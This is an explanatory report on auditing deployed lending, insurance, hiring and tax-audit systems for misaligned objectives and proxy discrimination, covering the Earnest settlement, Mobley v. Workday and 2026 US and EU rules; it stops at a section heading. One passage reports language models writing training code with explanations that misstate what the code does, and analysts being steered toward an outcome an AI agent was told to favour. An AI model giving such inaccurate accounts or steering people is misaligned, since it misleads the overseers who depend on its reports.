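# Auditing deployed AI systems for misaligned objectives and proxy discrimination

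## What the audit looks for

Banks, insurers, employers and health services use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, what a driver pays for cover, which applicants get an interview and which patients receive extra care. Most of these systems are statistical models. A developer gives a computer the details and recorded results of many past cases, and the computer works out a formula that predicts the result from the details. The organisation then applies the formula to new people. An audit of a deployed system, one already in use on real cases, examines the formula and the rules and staff around it.

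The audit looks for two faults. The first is a misaligned objective, where the system optimises something measurable that differs from what its owner wants. The second is proxy discrimination, where people fare differently because of inputs that stand in for race, sex, age or another legally protected characteristic. A system with either fault can still predict very accurately.

### One loan application

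In July 2025, Earnest, a US student-loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million after a state investigation. The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, gives an unusually full public account of how a lender's system works, describing the company's lending stage by stage. Earnest denied the allegations, so the account below is the office's version.

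In 2016, Earnest automatically rejected anyone applying to refinance a student loan who was neither a US citizen nor a green card holder (a permanent resident). The office calls such rules "knockout rules", and Earnest then applied another round of them. It fed the remaining applicants' details into a model. One input was the Cohort Default Rate, a government figure for the average rate of loan default associated with a particular college.

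The model was a scorecard. Earnest's staff chose the inputs and their weights, hypothesizing that together they would predict default. (In a trained model, the computer sets the weights from past cases, but the rest of the process is the same.) Applicants with higher scores got better interest rates, and those who scored below a cut-off were refused.

Until 2018, underwriters, the staff who assess applications, then overrode the model's recommendation at their own discretion, although written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception. An applicant with a job at a top law firm might get a discount that the score did not support. A single manual adjustment could move an application above or below the cut-off. The applicant's outcome came after these steps and was either a refusal or a loan at a certain price, with a later record of repayment or default.

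An auditor who tested only the score would have missed both the immigration rule and the overrides. In *No AI Law?*, lawyers at Hudson Cook interpret the settlement as a warning against such narrow testing, because the investigators examined every automated stage that decided who went forward.

### Where the objective enters

The lender's aims enter this path at three points. The target variable is the recorded quantity that the developer trains the model to predict, such as default within two years. The loss function is the formula used in training to score how bad each wrong prediction is; the computer adjusts the model to make the total as small as it can. The cut-off turns a prediction into a decision.

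An invented example shows why the last two matter as much as the target. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $500 and a default costs it $9,500. If p is the chance of default, the expected gain on a loan is 500(1 − p) − 9,500p, which is positive only when p is below 5 per cent. A lender that refuses everyone above 3 per cent gives up profitable loans to reduce defaults. That may be sensible, but it is a different objective from maximizing expected profit, and the lender can adopt it without changing the model. Likewise, a loss function that weights all mistakes equally treats missing a default as no worse than refusing a good borrower, although missing a default costs this lender nineteen times as much.

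An objective gap is a difference between what the system optimises and what its owner intends or says it does. The idea follows *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), which asks auditors to write down an "ideal target" and compare it with the variable the model actually predicts. Some gap is nearly unavoidable. For example, the playbook points out that financial datasets contain income but no variable called creditworthiness.

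Gaps can also open gradually, without anyone choosing them. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a company they call CarCorp, which sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted finance. Its managers wanted better "leads" so that dealers would keep buying. The team first defined a good lead as someone a dealer could finance, and then, because dealers differ, as someone that particular dealer would approve. But few dealers shared their approval decisions. The team did have credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, in ranges that overlapped between suppliers, and people in the trade commonly believed that a score over 500 greatly improved a person's chances. So the team came to define a good lead as someone with a score over 500. The model did little better than chance for people near that score, and the company halted the project.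 By then, one of its analysts was explaining the failure as the difficulty of telling low scores from slightly higher ones, without mentioning lead quality.

The attorney general alleged that Earnest designed its later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate the company's earlier refinancing decisions. Such a model predicts what an underwriter would have decided rather than whether the borrower will repay, and it inherits any prejudices the underwriters had. Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024), a study of mortgage applications, explains that a model trained on biased decisions may use location or property type to match them more closely.

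### Protected characteristics and proxies

A protected characteristic is an attribute on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a lender quotes a Black applicant a higher rate than a white applicant with the same finances. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The nearest European equivalents are direct and indirect discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) explains in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that intent is irrelevant to indirect discrimination. The test is the practice's effect and whether the organisation can show a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary. The rules a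 regulator can enforce depend on the country, the sector and the year.

A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that stands in for a protected characteristic. A first name on a CV usually reveals sex. A browsing history can too, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes, though no single page visit would.

Postcode is the standard example of a proxy for race. In an invented case, a lender deletes race from its data and trains a model that takes 30 points off the score of anyone living in postcode A and none off anyone in postcode B. Each postcode has 1,000 applicants, with 800 Black and 200 white applicants in A, and 200 Black and 800 white applicants in B. Black applicants therefore lose 24 points on average and white applicants lose 6. The 18-point difference arises because race and postcode are correlated in the population, and deleting the race column does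 not change that correlation.

*An experiment on the mechanisms of racial bias in ML-based credit scoring* (2020), a Brazilian study, came close to showing directly that postcode can substitute for race in a credit model. The researchers took a model that used the first digits of the applicant's postcode, replaced those digits with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood, and trained it again. The two models had virtually identical error rates at every cut-off. In the new one, the more non-white neighbours a person had, the more this input raised the predicted chance of default. A lender using the original model could hardly have claimed that it was blind to race, although the researchers allow that the match could have other causes.

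Lawyers and practitioners disagree on how to classify proxy discrimination. Sharma (2026), writing as an employee of the lending company Upstart, says in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that training a model on features that carry the same information as race is arguably disparate treatment. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025), which covers European law, usually classifies accidental proxy discrimination as indirect discrimination. It distinguishes this from "masking", in which a company deliberately uses postcodes to hide that it is discriminating.

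Nor is every proxy improper. Credit scores differ between racial groups, and Sharma notes that US lenders nonetheless regard them as acceptable. (An input can also reveal group membership without affecting the score at all, which is why auditors test the two things separately.)

British car insurance shows how much an audit's findings can depend on which factors it accepts as justifying a price difference. BBC Verify collected thousands of quotes for identical drivers at different addresses. Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* reports that prices were a third higher in some English areas with the largest minority populations. Insurers had told the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, that they neither collect ethnicity data nor use it in pricing. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by the regulator's own researchers Barakov,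 Barrett and colleagues, then analysed 6.1 million policies. For Luton, the difference fell from almost £300 to £28, on a premium of £627, after adjusting for expected claims costs, the driver's age and a few other factors. The expected costs are the insurers' own forecasts, which can contain the same proxy as the prices, so adjusting for them might hide some proxy discrimination. This is less of a concern because claims actually paid followed broadly the same pattern across areas.

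### Why the two faults need separate tests

A system can have a sensible target and still discriminate through a proxy. Earnest built its refinancing scorecard to predict default, but the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that one input, the default rate at an applicant's college, penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The rate describes the college, so an applicant who had never missed a payment would lose points for other borrowers' defaults.

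A system can also have a misaligned objective without producing group differences. Imagine a lender that promises loans people can afford but trains its model to predict how much the lender will earn from interest and late fees. The model will give high scores to people who stay in debt. If such people are equally common among men and women, the lender might approve 40 per cent of each group. A test that compares selection rates, the share of each group that receives the favourable outcome, would then find nothing wrong. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) worry in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that an audit that takes the objective as given may certify a bad policy.

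A misaligned objective can also cause proxy discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to be poorer and to live further from work, they will score badly however well they do the job. Passi and Barocas, following earlier work by Barocas and Selbst, set out three ways in which the choice of target can disadvantage a group. First, the target may be unevenly distributed between groups, as punctuality is here. Second, the records may measure the target less accurately for some groups, as arrests mismeasure crime, and a test on the same records will not reveal the error. Third, the available inputs may predict the target less well for some groups, who then suffer more mistakes. The best-known case of mismeasurement is a US health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs when its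 users wanted to know their needs.

Tax audits supply the most thorough evidence. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, even though it does not collect data on race. They found a similar gap among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The main audit programme for these claimants looks for overclaimed credits. Using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, the researchers simulated selecting claimants by total unpaid tax instead, and found that Black claimants would then face fewer audits than others. People who hid business income owed the largest sums. They were disproportionately non-Black, and only part of what they owed was overclaimed credit.

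Whether the IRS had an objective gap depends on what it meant to do. It had stated the narrower aim publicly, so on that reading it made a policy choice that the system carried out. The target was a poor one for recovering unpaid tax, although the alternative would also have made each audit more expensive. The target also doesn't fully account for the disparity, which was larger than differences in overclaiming could explain. Elzayn and colleagues suspect that some inputs, such as stand-ins for child custody, predict less accurately for some groups.

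### Who carries out the audit

In an internal audit, staff of the organisation that uses the system examine it. They are usually the only people who can follow a case from input to outcome, but their weakness is that they are judging their own employer's choices.

Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that organisations often buy systems in which someone else has already made many of the important choices. Some effects of those choices appear only in use, and a vendor that tests its model before sale cannot know the buyer's applicants, cut-off, fixed rules or habits of overriding the model. The vendor also has an interest in the result. Ragnedda and Ruiu object to providers setting the benchmark, choosing the evidence and deciding what counts as success without outside scrutiny.

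Independent auditors have no stake in the result, but they can examine only what the organisation lets them see. Hiring them does not relieve the organisation of responsibility. For example, Earnest's settlement requires an internal oversight team and allows the company to hire a third party for its compliance review, but the company remains fully responsible.

A regulator conducting an investigation chooses the questions and can often compel answers. Earnest must hand over raw data on Massachusetts customers on reasonable request, and European data protection authorities can enter premises and order access to systems. The British insurers first gave the Financial Conduct Authority written explanations, which showed no sign of unlawful pricing, but the authority still examined their policy data. An organisation preparing for an investigation should assume that the regulator will check its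 assurances against its data too.

The internal audit follows a set order, and the auditors keep records from the first day. They first establish which laws and regulators apply. Next they write an objective record, which states what the system optimises, from the intended purpose down to the cut-off and the rules around it, and they test whether the target variable measures what the organisation intended. They then obtain or estimate data on protected characteristics, compare outcomes between groups, find the inputs that reveal group membership and test whether the system depends on them. If a disparity remains, they look for a less discriminatory alternative, which is another model or rule that serves the same legitimate purpose with a smaller group disparity.

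## What regulators examine

In 2026, US federal agencies withdrew from disparate impact, the legal theory behind most statistical tests of AI systems. Congress has not repealed the statutes, private plaintiffs can still sue, and several states have added their own rules. An auditor therefore has to establish which law applies to each system and who can enforce it.

### The rules in December 2026

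The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in US lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules under the Act, known as Regulation B. From 1977, these rules included an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its results. The bureau removed the test effective 21 July 2026 and now reads the Act as covering only intentional discrimination.

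The new wording of Regulation B still covers the intentional use of proxies. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide from a consumer-law group that opposes the change, quotes the bureau's exception for neutral criteria that function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people. An auditor of a US lender therefore needs evidence of why each input is in the model, as well as what effect it has. The bureau did not change the rules on refusal notices and record keeping.

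Two lawsuits seek to overturn the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington without asking for a temporary halt. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association filed the other suit on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig write that it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading.

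The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, took a similar step on 7 August, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, the commission promises to stop bringing disparate-impact claims but to keep pursuing intentional discrimination in credit, including discrimination hidden behind a supposedly neutral policy. The statement also criticizes two common audit tools: estimating race from surname and address, and the four-fifths rule. The FTC has also stopped monitoring three earlier settlements with car dealers, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

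Mortgages are different because the Fair Housing Act also covers them, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this Act allows disparate-impact claims. In January 2026, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in the Federal Register to withdraw its disparate-impact regulations. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* argues that withdrawal would leave the protection in place but make it harder to enforce, since courts would have to work out the details without HUD's regulations.

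Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal statute on hiring discrimination, and Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991. An applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

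On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, which would make each step of a disparate-impact case easier for employers. Under the opinion, a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Applicants would have to show from their first court filing that the practice itself, rather than an outside factor, caused the disparity. They would also have to produce specific evidence that an alternative practice works equally well. The opinion also rejects the current federal regulations on validation studies, which test whether a selection procedure predicts job performance.

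In their opinion, the Justice Department's lawyers reject the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, but keep the disparate-impact statute by confining it to practices that suggest intentional discrimination. The opinion is therefore somewhat narrower than Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) suggested when it described the opinion as declaring disparate-impact liability unconstitutional. The opinion is also not a court ruling. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that it binds only the EEOC, and Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* notes that private claims remain available.

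State law is moving the other way. Illinois amendments in force since 1 January 2026 require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and forbid discriminatory uses (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). They specifically forbid using postcodes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make an employer's bias testing relevant evidence in a discrimination case, including its quality, its results and the employer's response to them. New Jersey adopted disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover employers, landlords and lenders. NCLC counts New Jersey, California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York among the states with strong statutes on credit discrimination.

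On 1 January 2027, SB 26-189 replaces Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which provided for yearly impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care against discrimination. Auditors who planned around those duties should work from the new text.

Under the EU AI Act, systems are high-risk if they select job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness, or price life and health insurance. Car insurance is not on the list. Developers of these systems will have to examine their data for bias, and may in some cases use sensitive data to do so. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, but the existing bans on direct and indirect discrimination apply in the meantime.

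| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What the auditor should measure or keep |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B (US credit) | No effects test since 21 July 2026; intentional proxies remain unlawful | The reason for each input; the true reasons for each refusal; application records |
| Fair Housing Act (US home loans) | Disparate-impact claims stand; the housing department has proposed withdrawing its regulations | Group differences in approvals and prices; the business justification; alternatives considered |
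| Title VII (US hiring) | Statute unchanged; the June opinion binds the EEOC | Selection rates at each separate step; evidence that the step relates to the job; alternatives considered |
| New Jersey rules (jobs, housing, credit) | In force since December 2025 | Group differences and the justification for them |
| Illinois Human Rights Act (jobs) | AI amendments in force since 1 January 2026 | Notices to applicants and staff; any use of postcodes |
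| California regulations (jobs) | In force since 1 October 2025 | Bias tests and the response to them; four years of system data |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | In force from 1 January 2027 | A list of systems that affect Colorado residents, checked against the new text |
| New York City Local Law 144 (jobs) | In force; the city has enforced it since July 2023 | A yearly independent audit by sex and by race or ethnicity; proof of publication; notices to candidates |
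| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Duties due on 2 December 2027 | Bias checks on data; technical documentation; system logs for at least six months |

### A hiring case still before the court

*Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court for Northern California, may decide how far a software vendor is legally responsible for hiring decisions. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and every employer rejected him.

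Some rejections came within hours, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, and the plaintiffs infer from this that no person had looked at those applications. They also note that plaintiff Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, which could have signalled his race. They allege that Workday trains its AI on data on employers' existing workforces and that the AI could therefore reproduce past bias. Workday disputes this and says that its tools assess qualifications.

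The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join a collective action for age discrimination. Workday had argued that notifying such a large group was impractical, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to deny notice. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

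Workday then challenged the age claim, arguing in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, a view that two federal appeals courts share, HR Dive reported. The judge allowed the claim and in July refused Workday an early appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June, she had also let the claims under California law proceed.

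In September the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

Workday's November filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), are useful to an employer's auditor because they list the facts that are missing. Of the three features in the case, one compares a CV with a job posting, another scores how well an application matches a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them on different training data, and each employer chooses which to switch on. Workday says there is no evidence that the AI scored, sorted or screened the overwhelming majority of the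 people who joined the case. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages.

An employer could settle most of these questions from its own records. For each application, it needs to know which features were on, what their settings were, whether they produced a score, and whether a recruiter saw that score before deciding. It cannot get any of this information from a vendor's general test results.

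An audit also needs the records of successful applicants, as one of Workday's arguments shows. The company says the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. But people join such a case because employers rejected them. Even if a feature doubled the rejection rate for older applicants, the people who joined would still report rejections from both groups of employers. Only a comparison that includes the people who got interviews could reveal the difference.

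### What Massachusetts alleged against Earnest

The Massachusetts attorney general's case against Earnest, the student lender whose decision process the previous section described, covers much more than statistics. The office brought it under the state's consumer protection law, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices in general. It had warned companies in April 2024 that existing laws applied to AI, according to the office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

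The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, never tested the effect of certain individual inputs, and did not check files from its manual underwriting for fair-lending problems. The office treated these omissions themselves as part of an unfair practice. On that theory, a lender could be at fault for failing to test even if the test would have found no problem.

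Earnest's refinancing model used the Cohort Default Rate, the default rate at an applicant's college, until 13 September 2017. The alleged racial disparity affected both approvals and loan terms. The settlement includes no approval rates or estimate of the disparity, so other lenders cannot learn from it how large a disparity the office would tolerate.

The office alleged that each use of this input violated ECOA and was also an unfair practice under state law. The ECOA claim would now conflict with the CFPB's rule. The state claim would not depend on that rule, although a defendant could still urge a Massachusetts court to follow the federal reading.

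Earnest had dropped the input almost eight years before the settlement. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months, so a lender that kept only the minimum could not reconstruct what a model that old had done. Lenders therefore still need to preserve evidence about a questionable input after replacing it.

Until 30 June 2023, the lender Earnest automatically refused non-citizens without green cards before they had submitted a full application and without considering whether they could repay. The rule applied to all three of its loan products.

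Regulation B has long allowed lenders to consider immigration status when they assess their ability to recover a debt. The office objected to the automatic refusal, which it said created a risk of disparate outcomes by national origin. It did not need to measure a disparity to allege this. An auditor can find such a rule in the system's settings but might miss its effects in the data, since selection rates calculated from completed applications exclude the people the lender turned away at the start.

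Earnest's model was built on its underwriters' discretionary decisions. The underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written guidance on how to balance them. They also had no written policy for departing from the model's recommendation, and no practice of recording how they reached such decisions. In internal messages, staff were unsure whether to approve applications, discussed individual underwriters' biases, and worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments. Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes.

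The missing records also make it harder to correct the later model, which Earnest allegedly built to replicate these decisions. Suppose an underwriter approved one weak application because the borrower had a signed job offer and another because he liked the borrower's college. With no reasons on file, the two approvals look identical in the training data, and nobody can remove the second without losing the first. An auditor should therefore ask who or what produced the outcomes a model learned from before examining how well it predicts them.

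**Inaccurate reasons for refusal.** US lenders must tell rejected applicants the specific reasons. Earnest's employees chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times, the menu lacked some of the educational inputs the models used, including the Cohort Default Rate, the rank of the applicant's school and the type of degree. When the true reason was missing, employees picked another. An applicant refused largely because of her college might have read that the problem was something else and tried in vain to fix it.

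Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons for refusals. When that model produced no reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the application, with no insight into how it had reached its result. An auditor can test for this fault by comparing the reasons sent in a sample of refusals with the inputs that lowered each score. The test needs no data on race or sex. It also remains as relevant as it was in 2025, because the CFPB did not change the rule on refusal notices.

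Earnest's own policy required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion complied with its fair-lending policy. The office alleged that no employee had ever sent one. This is probably the easiest of the faults to find, because an auditor can list the criteria added since the policy began and check whether each has a certificate.

Only the allegation about the Cohort Default Rate rests directly on a difference between racial groups. For most of the others, the evidence was policies, menus, messages and missing documents. The settlement therefore requires Earnest to test its fixed rules and monitor its manual decisions as well as its models.

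### Two counts of the same companies in New York

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek civil penalties.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's reviewers had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17. If their count is right, the city's reviewers found at most about 6 per cent of the problems.

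No tribunal has ruled on the 17 instances of potential non-compliance, which concern the law's requirements on audits and notices. A company could meet or violate those requirements whether or not its software discriminates.

The Comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) attributes this partly to inaccurate compliance reviews and partly to poor handling of complaints. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about such tools, and three-quarters of them never reached it. Even a good helpline would have limits, because applicants seldom know that software has scored them, let alone that an employer should have published an audit. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations,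 and DCI Consulting advises employers to expect stronger enforcement.

In an earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents as a job applicant might. They checked 391 employers and found audit reports for 18 (about 5 per cent) and notices to candidates for 13 (about 3 per cent).

These figures do not mean that 95 per cent of the employers broke the law, because an employer without a qualifying tool has nothing to publish, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. Under the city's rules, software "substantially assists" a decision only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. A company whose recruiters see a score but can ignore it may conclude that the law does not apply. Outsiders cannot distinguish that company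 from one that is hiding a tool, a problem the researchers call "null compliance".

Employers' discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools may also distort the published audits. Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8, the level below which the four-fifths rule calls for scrutiny. The tools may have been good, but employers with worse results had a reason to decide that theirs weren't covered, so the published reports are an unreliable benchmark for other audits.

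The Comptroller's staff and the students counted different things, so their rates are not comparable. But both exercises suggest that an employer's files may lack the reasoning behind its decision that a tool does or does not qualify. That reasoning should cover how recruiters use the score in practice. A policy that calls the score advisory will not be very convincing if recruiters almost never interview anyone with a low score.

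The audit that Local Law 144 requires covers only sex and race or ethnicity, so a clean published result does not rebut an age claim like the one against Workday. In some circumstances the audit may also use data from other employers, whose applicants and settings may be quite different.

### Does weaker federal enforcement make audits unnecessary?

Some organisations may conclude from the federal changes that they can stop testing for group differences. A lender that offers only credit cards or car loans has a stronger case for stopping than advocates of auditing tend to admit. Neither the CFPB nor the FTC will now bring a disparate-impact claim against it. ECOA allows private lawsuits for up to five years, so a refusal in December 2026 could lead to a lawsuit as late as December 2031, under a different administration. But the Act also protects lenders that follow an official rule in good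 faith, even if the CFPB later withdraws the rule or a court strikes it down. That defence could defeat many federal claims about the present period.

Testing also carries risks. A plaintiff may obtain a study that reveals a disparity, and a company that acts on the study may instead be accused of intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

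The opinion relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, saw that white candidates had done better and discarded the results for fear of a disparate-impact claim. The court held that discarding them was unlawful because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would have lost such a claim. Bloomberg Government reported in June that the opinion could complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing.

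But *Ricci* is weak support for not measuring disparities. New Haven went wrong by discarding test results because of their racial pattern after candidates had already earned them. The court expressly allowed employers to consider, before using a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. That favours comparing models before deployment and choosing between them on documented grounds of accuracy and relevance. The Office of Legal Counsel's language might cover some of those choices too, and employers cannot be certain that courts will reject it. That risk is a better reason to take legal advice about how to respond to a disparity than to avoid measuring it, particularly when plaintiffs can commission their own analysis.

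Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims over hiring and mortgages, and Workday has been defending one for nearly four years. States can also act under their own statutes, which the FTC acknowledges its policy does not override. Massachusetts announced the Earnest settlement less than three months after the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact low priority. The CFPB's good-faith defence does not protect lenders under state law or the Fair Housing Act.

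Even under the new federal rules, a lender may have to explain a suspicious input. Suppose an investigator finds that a model penalises certain postcodes and suspects that someone chose them to exclude Black applicants. A dated record of why the lender added the input, what it predicts and which alternatives the lender tried would be good evidence against that suspicion. Without one, the lender would have to rely on its employees' memories. The record could also hurt the lender if it showed that managers had kept the input because it excluded Black applicants, which even the present CFPB forbids.

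Much of the audit doesn't depend on disparate impact. Lenders must still give accurate reasons for refusals, and the FTC can still act against deceptive practices. The lender in the earlier example, which promised affordable loans but pursued late fees, could be in trouble for deception alone. It also has a commercial interest in knowing whether its system does what its managers intended.

The argument for stopping is therefore strongest for one part of the audit, the test for unintentional group differences, at a company that makes no home loans and operates only in states whose laws do not cover such differences. Few large lenders fit that description. NCLC counts Mississippi as the only state with no credit discrimination statute, although some other states' laws do not clearly cover disparate impact. Employers have a weaker argument for stopping, because Title VII applies in every state,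 and Arnall Golden Gregory still advises them to document the business necessity of their hiring and screening practices.

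## Writing down what the system optimises

An objective record covers one system making one kind of decision. Seven of its eight fields cover the steps from the organisation's purpose to the final decision in a case, and the eighth covers the incentives of the team that runs the system. The auditor attaches evidence to every entry and then tries to prove the entry wrong.

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, explain that US law already requires makers of medical devices to define a device's "intended use" and to keep a design history file, which holds the evidence that they followed the required steps. Raji and colleagues also warn that yes/no questions can turn a checklist into box-ticking. A field about the cut-off is therefore more useful if people have to write what it is, who chose it and why, rather than just tick that someone has approved it.

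### Purpose, target and training data

The record opens with **the decision and its intended purpose**, for instance "decide whom to lend to, so that we lend to people who can repay without hardship". The evidence is the project's approval paper, any contract with a vendor, the organisation's public statements and interviews with the managers responsible. The dates matter because someone who writes down the purpose after the model is built may simply describe the model. CarCorp, which ended up defining a good sales lead as a person with a credit score over 500, could have started from that definition and produced a record with no objective gap. To catch this, the auditor can ask managers and front-line staff to write down the purpose separately before they see the record.

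The entry for the **target variable** gives its database column, its definition, the period it covers and who or what produced its values. It also lists the class labels, which are the categories that divide up the target's possible values (Zuiderveen Borgesius, quoting Barocas and Selbst). A lender might label a borrower "bad" after 90 days of missed payments. Changing that to 30 days would produce a different model with the same stated aim. The evidence for the entry is the code that builds the training table. The auditor can take 50 past cases, work out their labels by hand from the original records and compare them with the labels in the table.

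The entry should also list the targets that developers rejected, with reasons. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a Latin American government's model that scored 3.9 million children, supposedly for their risk of vulnerability. Its developers tried five possible targets and picked entry into a programme that separates children from their families, because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer severe violations of their rights without ever entering such a programme, sometimes because it has no room for them. If the developers had been required to record that they chose the target because it was the easiest to predict, someone might have objected before launch.

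*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that are impossible to observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that are measurable but missing from the data, such as detailed health needs. The record should state which kind the target is, because collecting more data can help only if the target can be measured.

Past decisions can also distort the labels. Suppose a hospital gave its sickest patients extra care and the care worked. Their records show good outcomes, so a model trained on those records will treat similar patients as low-risk. The hospital wanted to know how a patient would fare without the extra care, but the model predicts how similar patients fared under the past mixture of extra and ordinary care. One remedy is to train only on patients who had ordinary care, which works if the data include enough comparable patients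 and record whatever influenced both the choice of care and the outcome.

Language models often make this mistake when they write the training code. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested 11 models. Without a hint in the prompt, the newest models avoided the mistake in 23 per cent of child-welfare responses and 2 per cent of health-care responses. When the prompt explained how past decisions affected outcomes, they avoided it at least 99 per cent of the time.

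The explanations that came with the code were not always reliable. According to one, the code would rank children by their risk "if a case were not screened in", meaning without an investigation. But the code trained its model on both investigated and uninvestigated children, so it could not estimate that risk. The auditor should therefore fill in the record from the code. Zhang and Coston advise checking which columns the code uses for the outcome, the inputs and the past decision, which records it trains on, how it weights them and how it generates predictions. They also cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92 per cent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour. For this reason, the entry should name the person who chose the target and note whether an AI assistant suggested it.

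The next entry is **who is missing from the training data**. The evidence is the filters in the database query, with a count of records before and after each one. The auditor can detect a false entry by comparing the training table with the log of people the system has scored. In the child-welfare case, the developers left out children aged 16 and 17 and children without information about their parents, yet the system scored them every month. Lenders have a similar gap. Applicants they refused have no repayment history with them, so a lender that claims its training outcomes cover all applicants is almost certainly wrong.

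### From the loss function to the final decision

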